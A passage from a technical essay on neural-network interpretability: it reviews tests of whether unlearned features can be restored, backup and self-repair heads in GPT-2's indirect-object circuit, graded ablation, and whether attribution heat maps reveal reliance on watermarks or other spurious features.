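The study by Jang and colleagues shows what can happen without this comparison. They took image classifiers that had unlearned one class, such as birds, and used a sparse autoencoder to find the elements that went with it. They then moved each of these elements towards its value in the original network:

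new value = h_unlearned + α(h_original − h_unlearned)

Setting α = 1 would copy the original value, but Jang and colleagues used α = 10, which goes far past it. Most of the 12 methods they tested failed the test, and they conclude that those methods only suppress the class.

But one of the 12 methods was to retrain without any bird pictures, and its accuracy on birds also jumped, from 0% to 95.7%. Jang and colleagues explain that the network had started from a general-purpose model, which could already represent birds. They may be right, but the test also inserts information from the original network, so the recovered answers may not come from anything the retrained network had kept.

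In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) try to restore a forgotten class without using real pictures. They generate random activations, label the ones the classifier is least sure about as the forgotten class, and retrain the last layer on these together with confidently classified ones. From the resulting score, they subtract the score of a network retrained without the class. Several unlearning methods allowed substantial recovery, but only some allowed more than the retrained network did.

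Slow relearning doesn't prove removal either. Deeb and Roger note that some methods specifically make fine-tuning slower or harder. Such a method could leave a watermark's representation intact and still pass a test of relearning speed.

### Whether a capacity to use is use

Critics of the restoration account can accept all this evidence and still object that a network can be able to use a feature without using it. A former smoker who could easily start again does not smoke. Similarly, the mark on a picture never changes Muted's answer, even if an engineer could easily make it do so. The comparison with a fragile glass also supports the critics' objection, because a glass can be fragile without being broken.

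The account also gives odd results for networks that have never relied on a feature. Suppose a network trained only on unmarked pictures has learned to detect sharp edges. It might learn to rely on a watermark after ten training steps, and a strict version of the account would then imply that it is not free of the watermark now. Comparing it with a control network avoids this result but changes the question to whether the earlier training left something behind, which could be true even if the network no longer uses the feature.

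Defenders can reply that owners who ask whether a classifier has stopped using a watermark usually want to rely on the answer after the next update. That is a good reason to run restoration tests, but Muted still does not use the watermark, even though it could easily start to. An owner who lets customers fine-tune the classifier should worry about that possibility, whereas one who never changes the weights can mostly ignore it.

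## Whether backup components use a feature before they are needed

When an engineer deletes neuron a in Standby, the output stays the same because b switches on, and the equations show that b was at 0 until then. Language models show similar self-repair. Deleting an important component often does less damage than expected because later components change what they contribute. Researchers disagree about whether those components were idle beforehand, like b, or already influencing the answer.

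Backup components that don't use the feature until they are needed would be the harder case for the watermark classifier's owner, because tests on the intact network may not reveal them.

### The indirect-object circuit

Much of the evidence comes from one small task, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied in *Interpretability in the Wild*. GPT-2 Small, a language model with 144 attention heads, completes sentences that mention two people and then repeat one of the names, such as "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the plausible wrong answer is "John". They found that the right name's logit was higher than the wrong name's by 3.56 on average, and that it was the higher of the two 99.3% of the time.

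They traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, and others use this to steer later heads away from that name. Three "name mover" heads then attend to "Mary", taking most of their information from that word's position, and copy the name to the output. Two "negative name movers" instead lower the logit of the name they attend to.

When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers, the margin fell by only 5%, because other heads now supplied the name. They picked the eight heads with the largest direct effect after the knockout and called them backup name movers. They said these heads do not normally move the name to the output. But in the intact model, they observed that four of the eight behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both, and two copied "John". Since the heads were chosen for their effect after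 the knockout, the label "backup" does not show that they were idle before it.

An explanation that omits the backups can match the intact model and then fail once the name movers are gone. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed a test of completeness. If F is the average margin, C the proposed circuit and M the whole model, then

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small for every set K of heads in the circuit. Their own circuit passed when they chose K at random or removed one type of head at a time. A deliberate search for bad cases, however, found sets for which the gap was as large as 3.09, or 87% of the original margin.

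### The Hydra effect and ordinary text

Wang and colleagues guessed that backup components come from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. They gave the model 1,209 prompts about facts and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time. In many cases, a later attention layer then contributed more to the answer. They named this the Hydra effect.

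They also found a second kind of response: some late layers of ordinary neurons, which normally lower the logit of the model's top answer, lowered it less after an ablation. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. When it was the 23rd of 32 layers, nearly all of the response came from the layers that normally lower the logit.

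A toy model from the same paper shows why the two responses are easy to confuse. A component x normally equals the input u, and the output is x + f:

- erasure: f = −x, so the output is always 0
- self-repair: f = 0 while x = u, and f = u if x is removed, so the output is always u

Deleting x doesn't change the output in either case. But in the erasure case f was already cancelling x before the deletion, while in the self-repair case f did nothing until then.

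Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on ordinary text of the kind the models had trained on, rather than on these special prompts. They define self-repair as the change in the correct word's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from word to word, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

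Rushing and Nanda identified two ways a model compensates for a removed head, neither of which requires components that sit idle until needed. One is normalisation. Before scoring words, a language model divides its final activations by a measure of their overall size. Removing a head usually makes the activations smaller, so dividing by their size amplifies whatever is left. If the size falls by 2%, a logit of 10 gains about 0.2. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, though they regard the figure as rough.

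Rushing and Nanda call the other mechanism anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x. Ablating the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3x instead of x. A few neurons produced much of this effect on any given text, but the neurons differed between texts. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is "unlikely to have a single clear mechanistic explanation".

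Rushing and Nanda's observations also make the distinction between primary and backup heads less clear. GPT-2's backup name movers move names in more general text. They also began to do so on the indirect-object task when the experimenters gave them the activations that the name movers normally receive. Rushing and Nanda speculate that several heads can perform the same job, and that whichever comes first performs it and leaves a signal that the job is done. A backup would then be an ordinary head that does little on this kind of sentence.

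### Conditional co-ablation

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, begin with a proof that some tests of an intact model cannot find a reserve. In a simplified form of their example,

output = q + (1 − q)b

where q is 1 while the primary components work and 0 once someone removes them. The backup b is 1 throughout, and so is an irrelevant unit n that does not appear in the formula. While q is 1, the output is 1 whatever b is. So b and n have the same activation, the same gradient (0) and the same effect when ablated (none), and no score computed from these three quantities can tell them apart. Once q is 0, the output equals b.

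Standby is a slightly easier case because its reserve has a gradient of 1, while an irrelevant neuron has a gradient of 0. The example in the proof hides the backup completely because the factor (1 − q) acts after b instead of holding b at 0.

The remedy is to measure each candidate's effect twice, with the primary components present and with them removed. Let z be the model's logits, z_u the logits after ablating candidate u, z_S the logits after ablating the primary set S, and z_Su the logits after ablating both. The score is

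growth(u) = E(z_S − z_Su) − E(z − z_u)

where E measures the size of a change v in the logits:

E(v) = average over prompts of Σ pᵢ(vᵢ − v̄)²

Here pᵢ is the probability the intact model gives word i, and v̄ is the average of v weighted by those probabilities. Subtracting v̄ removes any shift that affects all words equally, because such a shift would not change the model's predictions. A component that matters equally in both conditions gets a score of 0, however important it is.

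Gong and colleagues tested this on the indirect-object circuit. On their prompts, zeroing the three name movers cut the margin of 2.57 by only 0.28. They then ranked the other 141 heads by growth. This ranking separated the documented backups from the other heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best standard attribution score on the intact model. When they instead removed each of sixteen other sets of three heads, matched to the name movers for the damage they did, the average AUROC was about 0.40. Normalisation did not explain most of the growth, since the backups kept about 80% of it when the experimenters held normalisation fixed.

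These results are strong evidence that the method finds heads whose importance grows, though only four of the eight documented backups were among its top eight heads. The comparison with intact-model scores also overstates the method's advantage. One measurement on the intact model, the correlation between the size of a head's output and the name movers' outputs, did nearly as well, with an AUROC of 0.93. This is consistent with the proof, which covers only scores that consider each unit by itself. The backups also attended to the right name about six times as strongly as other heads did, so they were recognisable before anything was removed.

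To test whether these heads are responsible for the repair, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and then froze eight heads at their outputs from the intact model, so that they could not respond to the removal. Freezing the documented backups lowered the margin by a further 0.57, and freezing the method's own top eight lowered it by 0.90. Freezing random heads lowered it by 0.27, with a wide spread. But freezing eight heads chosen by a gradient method lowered it by 1.36, and none of them was a documented backup. A large drop in the margin therefore shows that a set of heads matters after the removal, but not that they are backups.

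Neither test shows whether a component was idle beforehand. Comparing Duplicate and Standby with a third network, Erasing, demonstrates this. In Erasing, c = 0.7a and the output is a − c. The table gives the results on a marked picture, with growth computed from the squared change in the output.

| Network | Second neuron, before and after deleting a | Output after deleting a | Output if second neuron is frozen | Growth of second neuron |
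|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | 1, then 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Standby | 0, then 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Erasing | 0.7, then 0 | 0 | −0.7 | −0.49 |

Growth is the same for Duplicate's active copy and Standby's idle reserve. Freezing distinguishes the two, but it also causes a loss in Erasing, whose second neuron was active from the start. Growth is negative for c because c has nothing left to subtract once a is gone, so a ranking by growth tends to miss components like c.

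In GPT-2, the documented backups were already active in the intact model, where they directly added 0.57 to the margin. This rose to 1.68 after the removal. Ablating all eight in the intact model reduced the margin by 0.30, slightly more than the 0.28 for the three name movers. Ablating all eleven heads together reduced it by 1.30, nearly twice the sum of their separate effects (0.67). Each group apparently compensates for the loss of the other, which is closer to Duplicate than to Standby. Gong and colleagues still call the backups "dormant". Their example is head 6 in layer 10 (10.6), whose direct contribution rose from a low but nonzero 0.07 to 0.21.

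### Ablation as a dose

A deletion compares two states of a component, normal and absent, and gives no information about what happens in between. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, vary the component's signal by degrees instead. They asked four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. Each statement x had a partner x′ that differed only in the fact asserted and had the opposite answer. If a component's activations on the two are a(x) and a(x′), let m be their midpoint and Δ = a(x′) − a(x). The experimenter sets the component to

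a(λ) = m − (λ/2)Δ

At a dose of λ = 1, the component has its normal value, and at λ = −1 it has its value on the partner statement. At λ = 0, it has the midpoint of the two, which favours neither answer.

Any replacement value v therefore corresponds to a dose, 2(m − v)/Δ. Suppose a neuron is 5 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so m is 3. Setting it to zero is a dose of −1.5 on the true statement, which more than reverses the signal, and +1.5 on the false one, which strengthens it. With zero or mean ablation, the dose depends on the data instead of being chosen by the experimenter.

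In each model, Ahmad and colleagues found one or two neurons that carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. They varied the dose of these core neurons and measured the contribution of directions in later layers. At each dose they replaced a direction's activation with its value on the partner statement and recorded how far the margin for the correct verdict fell. A positive contribution E supports the correct verdict and a negative one opposes it. Between λ = −1 and λ = 1, contributions approximately followed a straight line:

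E(λ) = own + γλ

The slope γ is the effect of the core's signal through this direction, and "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the core. Of 81 later directions, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of them, which the paper calls counterweights. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ fairly well, explaining 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model.

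One neuron in Gemma shows the pattern. For true statements, its fitted line is −0.33 − 0.73λ, which gives −1.06 in the normal state, −0.33 at the midpoint and +0.40 with the core's signal reversed. In the intact model, the neuron pushed the output away from the correct verdict, and this push weakened as the core's signal did. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that compensation happens when existing opposition weakens, without any component needing to switch on.

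They also applied the method to GPT-2's indirect-object circuit, varying two of the three name movers, 9.6 and 9.9. They paired each sentence with a copy in which the two names were swapped. Of the ten circuit heads in later layers, the only ones the change could affect, seven followed the law, all as counterweights. One of the negative name movers, 10.7, had the steepest slope, at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13. They label five of the other six heads as backups, though one of these, 11.6, is not among the eight that Gong and colleagues used.

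Two other backups, 10.1 and 10.6, had slopes too close to zero to count. The remaining head, 11.10, had a curved response that became straight when the experimenters also controlled 10.7. Head 11.10 had apparently been receiving most of the core's signal through 10.7.

The main experiments cover one true-or-false task, with the answer read at a single position in the text, so the results may not apply to longer answers. The proportion of 68 in 81 is also weak evidence about networks in general, because the experimenters selected directions whose weights promote or suppress words such as "true", "wrong" and "lie".

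### Telling a graded reserve from a switch

Intermediate doses can distinguish a graded reserve from a switched one, which deletion cannot do. In Standby, a is 1 on a marked picture and 0 on the same picture without the mark, so a = (1 + λ)/2. Standby's reserve, b = W(1 − a), is graded. With a switched reserve, b stays at 0 until a falls below one half and then becomes W. The output is a + b in both cases.

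| Dose λ | a | Graded b | Switched b | Output with graded b | Output with switched b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ½ | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| −½ | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two reserves respond identically in the normal state and after complete deletion, but differently at the three doses between. A line fitted to b at doses of 1, 0 and −1 has a slope of −½ for both, so the slope alone does not distinguish them. But the line for the switch predicts 0.58 at λ = −½, where b is 1. The predictions at ½ and −½ are therefore better evidence against switches than the count of 68 slopes. They show that the average response was smooth, although Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that a gentle curve fitted better than a straight line.

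A smooth average may come from abrupt switches on individual inputs. Suppose each picture has its own threshold, b jumps from 0 to 1 when a falls below that threshold, and the thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Averaged over all pictures, b then equals 1 − a. Ahmad and colleagues fitted their lines to averages over hundreds of statement pairs, so their results can't rule out such switches.

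A straight line is also compatible with an idle reserve. On unmarked pictures, the graded b is 0 at every dose, so its contribution on a marked picture is simply its own value, (1 − λ)/2, or

E(λ) = ½ − ½λ

It follows the law perfectly and counts as a counterweight, but it contributes nothing in the intact network. To tell whether a component was idle, we need its contribution at λ = 1, which is own + γ. For the Gemma neuron this was −1.06, so it was active. The negative slopes of GPT-2's backup heads don't show whether those heads were idle.

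### How far the findings conflict

The two papers agree that the response is gradual. Gong and colleagues also weakened the three name movers by a quarter at a time. The average loss from ablating a single documented backup rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and finally 0.104. The loss started above zero and rose in nearly equal steps, as we would expect if the backups were already working and responded in proportion to the weakening.

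Ablating the backups in the intact model lowered the margin, so they were already supporting the right name. "Releasing an opposition" describes them badly, because they add more to that name when the name movers fail. The phrase fits the negative name mover 10.7 well, since it subtracts less from the right name in the same situation.

The findings on head 10.6 conflict more directly. Gong and colleagues use it as their example of a backup that becomes active, but Ahmad and colleagues found no reliable response. One possible reason is that the dose experiment left the third name mover, 10.0, able to compensate. Another is that exchanging the names changes which name the core heads write, but not whether they write one. At the midpoint they write a mixture of both. If 10.6 responds when the core heads write no name, as Rushing and Nanda's idea of a "job done" signal would suggest, no dose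 between 1 and −1 would have much effect on it, but zeroing the heads would. Also, one paper measured a direct contribution and the other a total effect.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured released suppression separately from other responses on the same task. Their accounting is

H = D − R − B − N

where H is the fall in the margin, D the direct contribution lost with the ablated heads, R the reduction in suppression, B the change in all other components' contributions and N the effect of normalisation. When they ablated ten heads in GPT-2 XL, repair came to 0.97. Other components supplied 0.51 of it and reduced suppression 0.32. The suppressing heads had been lowering the margin by 0.41 beforehand, so their part really was a release. That explains about a third of the repair, which counts against a single explanation for all of it. The other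 0.51 is not evidence of idle reserves either, because B includes increases from heads that were already contributing.

It is also unclear how the signal reaches the backups. Ahmad and colleagues found steeper slopes where a direction's input weights lined up with the core's output weights, which suggests a fairly direct connection. Gupta and colleagues tested such a connection by removing the ablated heads' output from only the inputs of selected backup heads. The backups hardly responded, although they did respond to full ablation, so their response apparently depended on changes elsewhere in the network.

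The amount of repair also varies with model size. Gupta and colleagues found that, for a lost contribution of 0.5, a Pythia model with 410 million parameters repaired all of the damage, while one with 12 billion repaired only about a quarter. Backups still limited the damage in the larger model. When the lost contribution was 0.85, freezing selected backups raised the damage from 0.58 to 0.88, even though the attention heads outside the ablated and suppressing groups had a net response of only 0.07. Increases in some heads may have cancelled decreases in others, so a small net response is poor evidence that nothing is compensating.

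### What each view implies for claims of disuse

The dispute affects how the owner should test individual components, but not whether the whole network uses the watermark. If adding the watermark changes the network's answer, the network uses it, whatever its backup components are doing.

If backup components are idle until they are needed, the owner has to repeat the tests after removing the component that carries the watermark. Conditional co-ablation does this with only two measurements per candidate, but it requires identifying that component first.

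If the compensating components are already active, the owner can find them in the intact network by measuring each one's contribution instead of the net output. A weak response to the watermark can then be the result of cancellation. In Erasing, the mark raises the output by only 0.3 because c cancels most of what a adds. Deleting c would raise the mark's effect to 1, much as deleting b from S + a − b exposes the effect b had cancelled.

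An experiment on GPT-2's circuit could settle much of the disagreement. The experimenter would weaken all three name movers together in small steps, once towards zero and once towards the other name, and measure each backup's total effect on each prompt at every step. An idle backup's effect would start at zero, then either jump at some point if the backup turns on abruptly or rise steadily if it responds gradually. The effect of a backup that was already active would start away from zero, and its sign would show whether the backup had been helping or opposing the right answer.

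The published averages suggest that the eight backups as a group would start above zero, though some heads, such as 10.6, would start close to zero. Measuring each prompt separately would also show whether a head is idle on some sentences and active on others, as we should expect if backups are ordinary name movers that this task seldom requires.

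## Whether heat maps can separate features in the same place

Backup components make a feature hard to trace because several parts of a network carry it. Features are also hard to trace when one part of a picture or network carries several of them. Suppose a classifier learns from pictures of red discs, labelled 1, and blue squares, labelled 0. It can tell them apart by colour, shape or a mixture of the two, and both features occupy the same pixels.

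Near the end of an image classifier, the activations usually form a coarse grid with several numbers, called channels, at each position. Let Aₖ(p) be the credit that an attribution method assigns to channel k at position p. The heat map shows only the sum at each position:

map(p) = Σₖ Aₖ(p)

Suppose the object fills a single position, where channel c is 1 for red and 0 for blue, and channel s is 1 for a disc and 0 for a square. On a red disc, c and s get credits of 1 and 0 if the classifier's output is c, and 0 and 1 if its output is s. The heat map shows the sum of the credits, which is 1 either way, so the map for a red disc stays the same when the classifier switches from colour to shape during retraining.

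A sharper heat map might highlight the corners of a square for a shape classifier and its whole surface for a colour classifier, but this difference is hard to see in ordinary photographs. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) describes classifiers of bird species whose heat maps usually cover the head or upper body, whatever the species. The maps look almost identical, so one can only guess whether colour, texture or the shape of a body part mattered. This problem motivated Concept Relevance Propagation, a method for tracing single concepts.

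### A two-by-two test

Testing the classifier on all four combinations of colour and shape shows whether it uses colour, shape, or both. The table includes two mixed classifiers, one that requires both features and one that accepts either.

| Picture | Colour: c | Shape: s | Both: min(c, s) | Either: max(c, s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red disc | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red square | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue disc | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
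| Blue square | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Heat map at the object, red disc | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the baseline is an empty picture, where c and s are both 0, completeness requires the credits to add up to the output, and only the object's position can receive any. All four classifiers therefore have the same map on a red disc. Their maps differ on red squares and blue discs, but each map's total is just the output, which the experimenter has already seen.

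The four outputs y also give the size of each feature's effect:

colour effect = ½[y(red disc) − y(blue disc) + y(red square) − y(blue square)]

interaction = y(red disc) − y(red square) − y(blue disc) + y(blue square)

The colour effect is 1 for the colour classifier, 0 for the shape classifier and ½ for both mixed classifiers. The interaction distinguishes the mixed classifiers, since it is 1 for the one that requires both features and −1 for the one that accepts either. To show that a classifier doesn't use colour, we must show that the colour effect is zero for discs and for squares separately, because opposite effects would cancel in the average.

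The test should record scores as well as labels, because a classifier that computes 0.7c + 0.3s and outputs 1 when the result is above 0.5 gives the same four labels as the pure colour classifier.

### Cue-conflict tests of shape and texture

The best-known test of this kind uses only the two mismatched combinations. In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues made pictures with the shape of one class and the texture of another, and found that image classifiers more often named the texture while people more often named the shape. The usual summary is a ratio,

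shape bias = nₛ / (nₛ + nₜ)

where nₛ and nₜ count the answers that match the shape and the texture.

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that a classifier that names the shape 8% of the time and the texture 2% of the time has the same shape-to-texture ratio as one that names them 80% and 20% of the time. A rise in shape bias may therefore mean only that the classifier has become worse at texture. The cue-conflict test also usually restricts the classifier to a short list of labels. If its top three answers are, in order, "rabbit", "cat" and "dog", and "rabbit" is not on the list, the test records "cat".

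When ordinary classifiers could choose any label for the standard pictures, they named the shape 4% of the time and the texture 21% of the time. With the restricted list, they named the shape 20% of the time and the texture 30% of the time. Shape bias calculated from these averages rises from 16% to 40%, even though the networks and pictures are the same.

The pictures are also imperfect. Kim and colleagues found that outlines often remain visible in the supposed texture, and that one cue can hide the other, as when an elephant's skin covers a keyboard so thickly that nobody can recognise the keyboard. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) adds that a choice between shape and texture overlooks colour, which comes with the texture. If an experimenter crosses two features while a third accompanies one of them, the experiment still cannot separate the third feature from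 the one it accompanies.

Even a clean conflict between cues shows only which cue the network follows. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, examine an alternative, which is to weaken one feature at a time and measure how much accuracy falls. An earlier study had found that disrupting shape reduced accuracy more than disrupting texture, but this may be because its shape edits destroyed more of what distinguishes the classes.

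To make the edits comparable, they represented 800 pictures from 16 classes by simple hand-designed measurements and computed J, the spread between classes divided by the spread within them. The damage done by an edit is then

1 − J(edited) / J(original)

At equal damage, all five convolutional networks tested lost more accuracy when blurring weakened texture than when a warped grid disrupted shape, which reversed the earlier conclusion. But in a check on representative settings, the blur also reduced one measure of shape, the correlation of local brightness changes, to 0.57 of its original value. Because the blur affected both, the result is better evidence about blurring and warping than about texture and shape.

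### What heat maps highlight in watermarked pictures

A watermark is easier to edit than texture, so it gives a fairer test of heat maps. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues made a prominent case for heat maps by using one to find that a classifier of horse pictures was using a photographer's watermark. Clark and colleagues asked whether the map would have highlighted the watermark even if the classifier had not been using it.

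They used their three kinds of cat-and-dog classifier, trained with the watermark informative, uninformative or absent. They trained 25 networks of each kind, using five random starts on each of five splits of the data. They then made heat maps of test pictures with and without the mark, using five methods. Integrated gradients and Gradient SHAP are based on gradients. Deconvolution and two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) instead pass a signal back from the output to the pixels, one layer at a time.

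For each map, they computed the watermark's relative importance:

RIW = average |credit| per watermark pixel / average |credit| per pixel in the whole picture

The mark covers 1,983 of a picture's 16,384 pixels, or 12%, so an RIW of 2 means that those pixels hold 24% of the total importance. The table shows the averages for marked dogs.

| Method | Mark informative in training | Mark uninformative | Mark absent |
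|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.36 | 1.21 | 1.72 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.80 | 1.64 | 2.31 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.79 | 1.63 | 2.26 |
| LRP-ε | 1.84 | 1.65 | 2.17 |
| LRP-αβ | 1.94 | 1.62 | 2.87 |
| Edge filter, no network | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 |

In every setting, importance in the watermarked area was roughly twice the picture's average, while the same area in unmarked pictures was close to average. This ratio (RIW) was highest for networks trained without watermarks. Across the three settings, whether the test picture had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in RIW, depending on the method, while whether the watermark had been informative or uninformative in training explained only 2% to 3%.

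The networks differed much more than their heat maps did. Test performance showed that only the first group relied on the watermark, but an owner who looked at the maps of a network from each of the first two groups would see a bright watermark in both.

The comparison with the third group is less clear because watermarks disturbed those networks too, so some of the importance in their maps may correctly reflect that influence. The networks trained with uninformative marks are better evidence because marks barely affected their AUROC, although individual scores could still have changed.

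The maps did contain some information about training. For all five methods, average RIW was higher when the mark had been informative, and the differences were far too consistent to be chance variation among test pictures. For integrated gradients on dogs, adding the mark raised RIW by 0.69 in networks trained with an informative mark and by 0.60 in networks trained with an uninformative one. Depending on the method, between 63% and 87% of the rise remained in networks that had no reason to rely on the mark. To detect the difference, an owner would need many pictures and some idea of how much RIW varies from one retraining to the next.

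Clark and colleagues attribute most of the effect to salience, the mark's visual prominence. To check this, they inverted the colour encoding so that 0 stood for the brightest value and 1 for the darkest. This changes the numbers but not what the picture shows, and the newly trained classifiers performed almost exactly as before. But Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now assigned less importance to the marked area than to the same area without a mark. Integrated gradients did the same, except in the networks trained without marks, where importance did not visibly shift. With Deconvolution and LRP-αβ, the mark still raised importance.

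For integrated gradients, this is partly a known effect of using a baseline of 0, which reduces the attribution given to pixels with low values. Even so, a bright watermark on the map is not proof that the network uses it as a shortcut.

They also tested lightness, a feature that has no location of its own. They trained classifiers to tell animals from vehicles after darkening half of the animal pictures and brightening half of the vehicle pictures. The classifiers' AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when lightness stopped being informative, which shows that they relied heavily on it. Yet with four of the five methods, brightening a picture raised the lightness channel's share of importance and darkening lowered it, whether or not lightness had been informative in training. Deconvolution did better, because the share changed only for networks that had learned to use lightness.

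These results come from simple convolutional networks and attribution methods with default settings, so other combinations might do better. But an owner who doesn't know whether the classifier uses a watermark cannot tune the settings by checking whether the map is correct.

### False alarms, and maps after debiasing

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, had found similar false alarms with hand X-rays, knee X-rays and pictures of dogs. They trained some networks on data where a visible tag always went with one class. To check whether a network relied on the tag, they added it to pictures the network had put in other classes and counted how many the network switched to the tag's class. They called a network "spurious" if it switched more than 85% of them and "normal" if it switched fewer than 10%.

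They then scored each heat map of a tagged picture on its visual similarity to an ideal map that highlights only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. Each cell gives the score for spurious networks, then for normal ones.

| Pictures | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | 0.65; 0.56 | 0.66; 0.53 | 0.67; 0.46 | 0.81; 0.61 |
| Knees | 0.51; 0.42 | 0.49; 0.48 | 0.47; 0.41 | 0.76; 0.63 |
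| Dogs | 0.71; 0.76 | 0.76; 0.73 | 0.79; 0.77 | 0.88; 0.81 |

On the dog pictures, the gradient maps of networks that did not rely on the tag matched the ideal map slightly better than those of networks that did. The absolute figures may overstate the problem, because the similarity score also rises when two maps are blank in the same places. But the small differences within each pair still show that a highlighted tag is poor evidence of reliance. The methods also performed poorly on a blurred background, a much less visible spurious feature.

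Comparing maps before and after retraining avoids part of this difficulty, because the same picture has the same salience both times. Sztukiewicz, Stępka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Relationship Between Debiasing and Artifact Removal Using Saliency Maps*, made this comparison for a network that recognised smiles in portraits. They chose the training pictures so that smiling correlated with wearing a necktie. They drew a rectangle around where the tie usually appeared and measured how much of the map's relevance fell inside it.

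Methods that suppress the necktie's direction in activation space moved relevance away from the rectangle, and so did fine-tuning meant to even out the network's errors between people with and without ties. Changing only the cutoff between "smiling" and "not smiling" did not change the maps, as expected, because the scores behind the labels stayed the same. A heat map can therefore fail to show that the labels have been debiased.

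This was a favourable case for heat maps, because ties and smiles are in different places. The results support using maps to check whether a network still responds to the tie's region, but the maps would not distinguish the tie from the collar beneath it. Two of the measures also count a lower score inside the rectangle as an improvement, which can mislead when relevance is negative. If the scores keep their signs, a region that goes from 0 to −0.5 counts as improved, even though the network has started to use it as evidence against a smile.

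### Signed, contrastive and concept-level maps

Defenders of heat maps can object that Clark and colleagues discarded useful information by taking absolute values. Suppose a watermark covers two pixels. One also shows the animal, so x₁ = S + W, and the other shows only background, so x₂ = W. A network trained on uninformative marks might learn to compute

x₁ − x₂ = S

Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor, because the network uses it to remove unwanted variation. With a baseline of 0, integrated gradients credits the two pixels with 1 and 0 on an unmarked dog, and with 2 and −1 on a marked one. The absolute values of the credits add up to 1 without the mark and 3 with it. The signed credits add up to 1 in both cases, which is correct because the mark doesn't change the output.

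Keeping the signs might therefore remove some false alarms. But suppression can't explain all of the watermark's importance, because the values were highest in networks trained without watermarks, which could not have learned to subtract them. Signs also don't help with the red disc, because its colour and shape both raise the score from the same position.

Contrastive maps remove evidence that several classes share. *CASE* (2025) proposes subtracting the part of a class's gradients that it shares with the classes the network most often confuses it with. This should help if the maps credit a bright watermark for both "dog" and "cat". A useful check in *CASE* is to map one picture for different classes and count how many top-ranked features the maps share. For the coloured shapes, however, both features distinguish the two classes, so subtracting what the classes share would not separate the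 features.

Concept-level attribution does address this case, because it weights the channels before adding them up. De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual-TCAV*, estimate a concept's direction from the difference between average activations on example pictures of it and on random pictures. This gives each channel a weight wₖ, from 0 to 1, for how closely it goes with the concept. The concept's credit is

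Σₚ M(p) Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(p)

where M(p) is how strongly the concept appears at position p, and the method keeps only positive credits. For the red disc, the colour concept has weights of 1 for c and 0 for s, and the shape concept has the reverse. The colour classifier then gets a colour credit of 1 and a shape credit of 0, although M and the ordinary heat map are the same for both concepts.

A cue-conflict test of the method used networks trained on pictures of cucumbers, taxis and zebras, some of which carried a small tag with the first letter of the class. The networks were then tested on pictures with the wrong tags. The more common the tags had been in training, the more often the wrong ones caused errors. For cucumbers, as these errors increased, the method gave less credit to the object and more to the misleading "T" tag. TCAV, an older method that considers only whether moving along a concept's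 direction raises or lowers the class score, gave high scores to both objects and tags in every network trained with tags.

TCAV did better than heat maps in Adebayo and colleagues' experiments. It gave fewer false alarms. The researchers also asked 200 people to judge whether a dog classifier was fit for use. Among those warned about possible spurious features, only the people who saw TCAV scores rejected the faulty classifier, and they gave it a median rating of 2 out of 5. Those who saw SmoothGrad heat maps gave it a median of 3. Without the warning, no method led people to clearly reject it. TCAV can test only the concepts that someone thinks to supply, and it failed on the blurred background even when given that concept.

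De Santis and colleagues also caution that credits for different concepts don't add up to the output. The same credit can be counted under several correlated concepts, and the total doesn't show whether an important concept is missing from the list. Their network trained entirely on tagged pictures ignored the "Z" tag and classified any picture without a "C" or "T" as a zebra. The method correctly gave "Z" almost no credit, but that result alone would not have revealed that the network relied on the absence of the other two letters.

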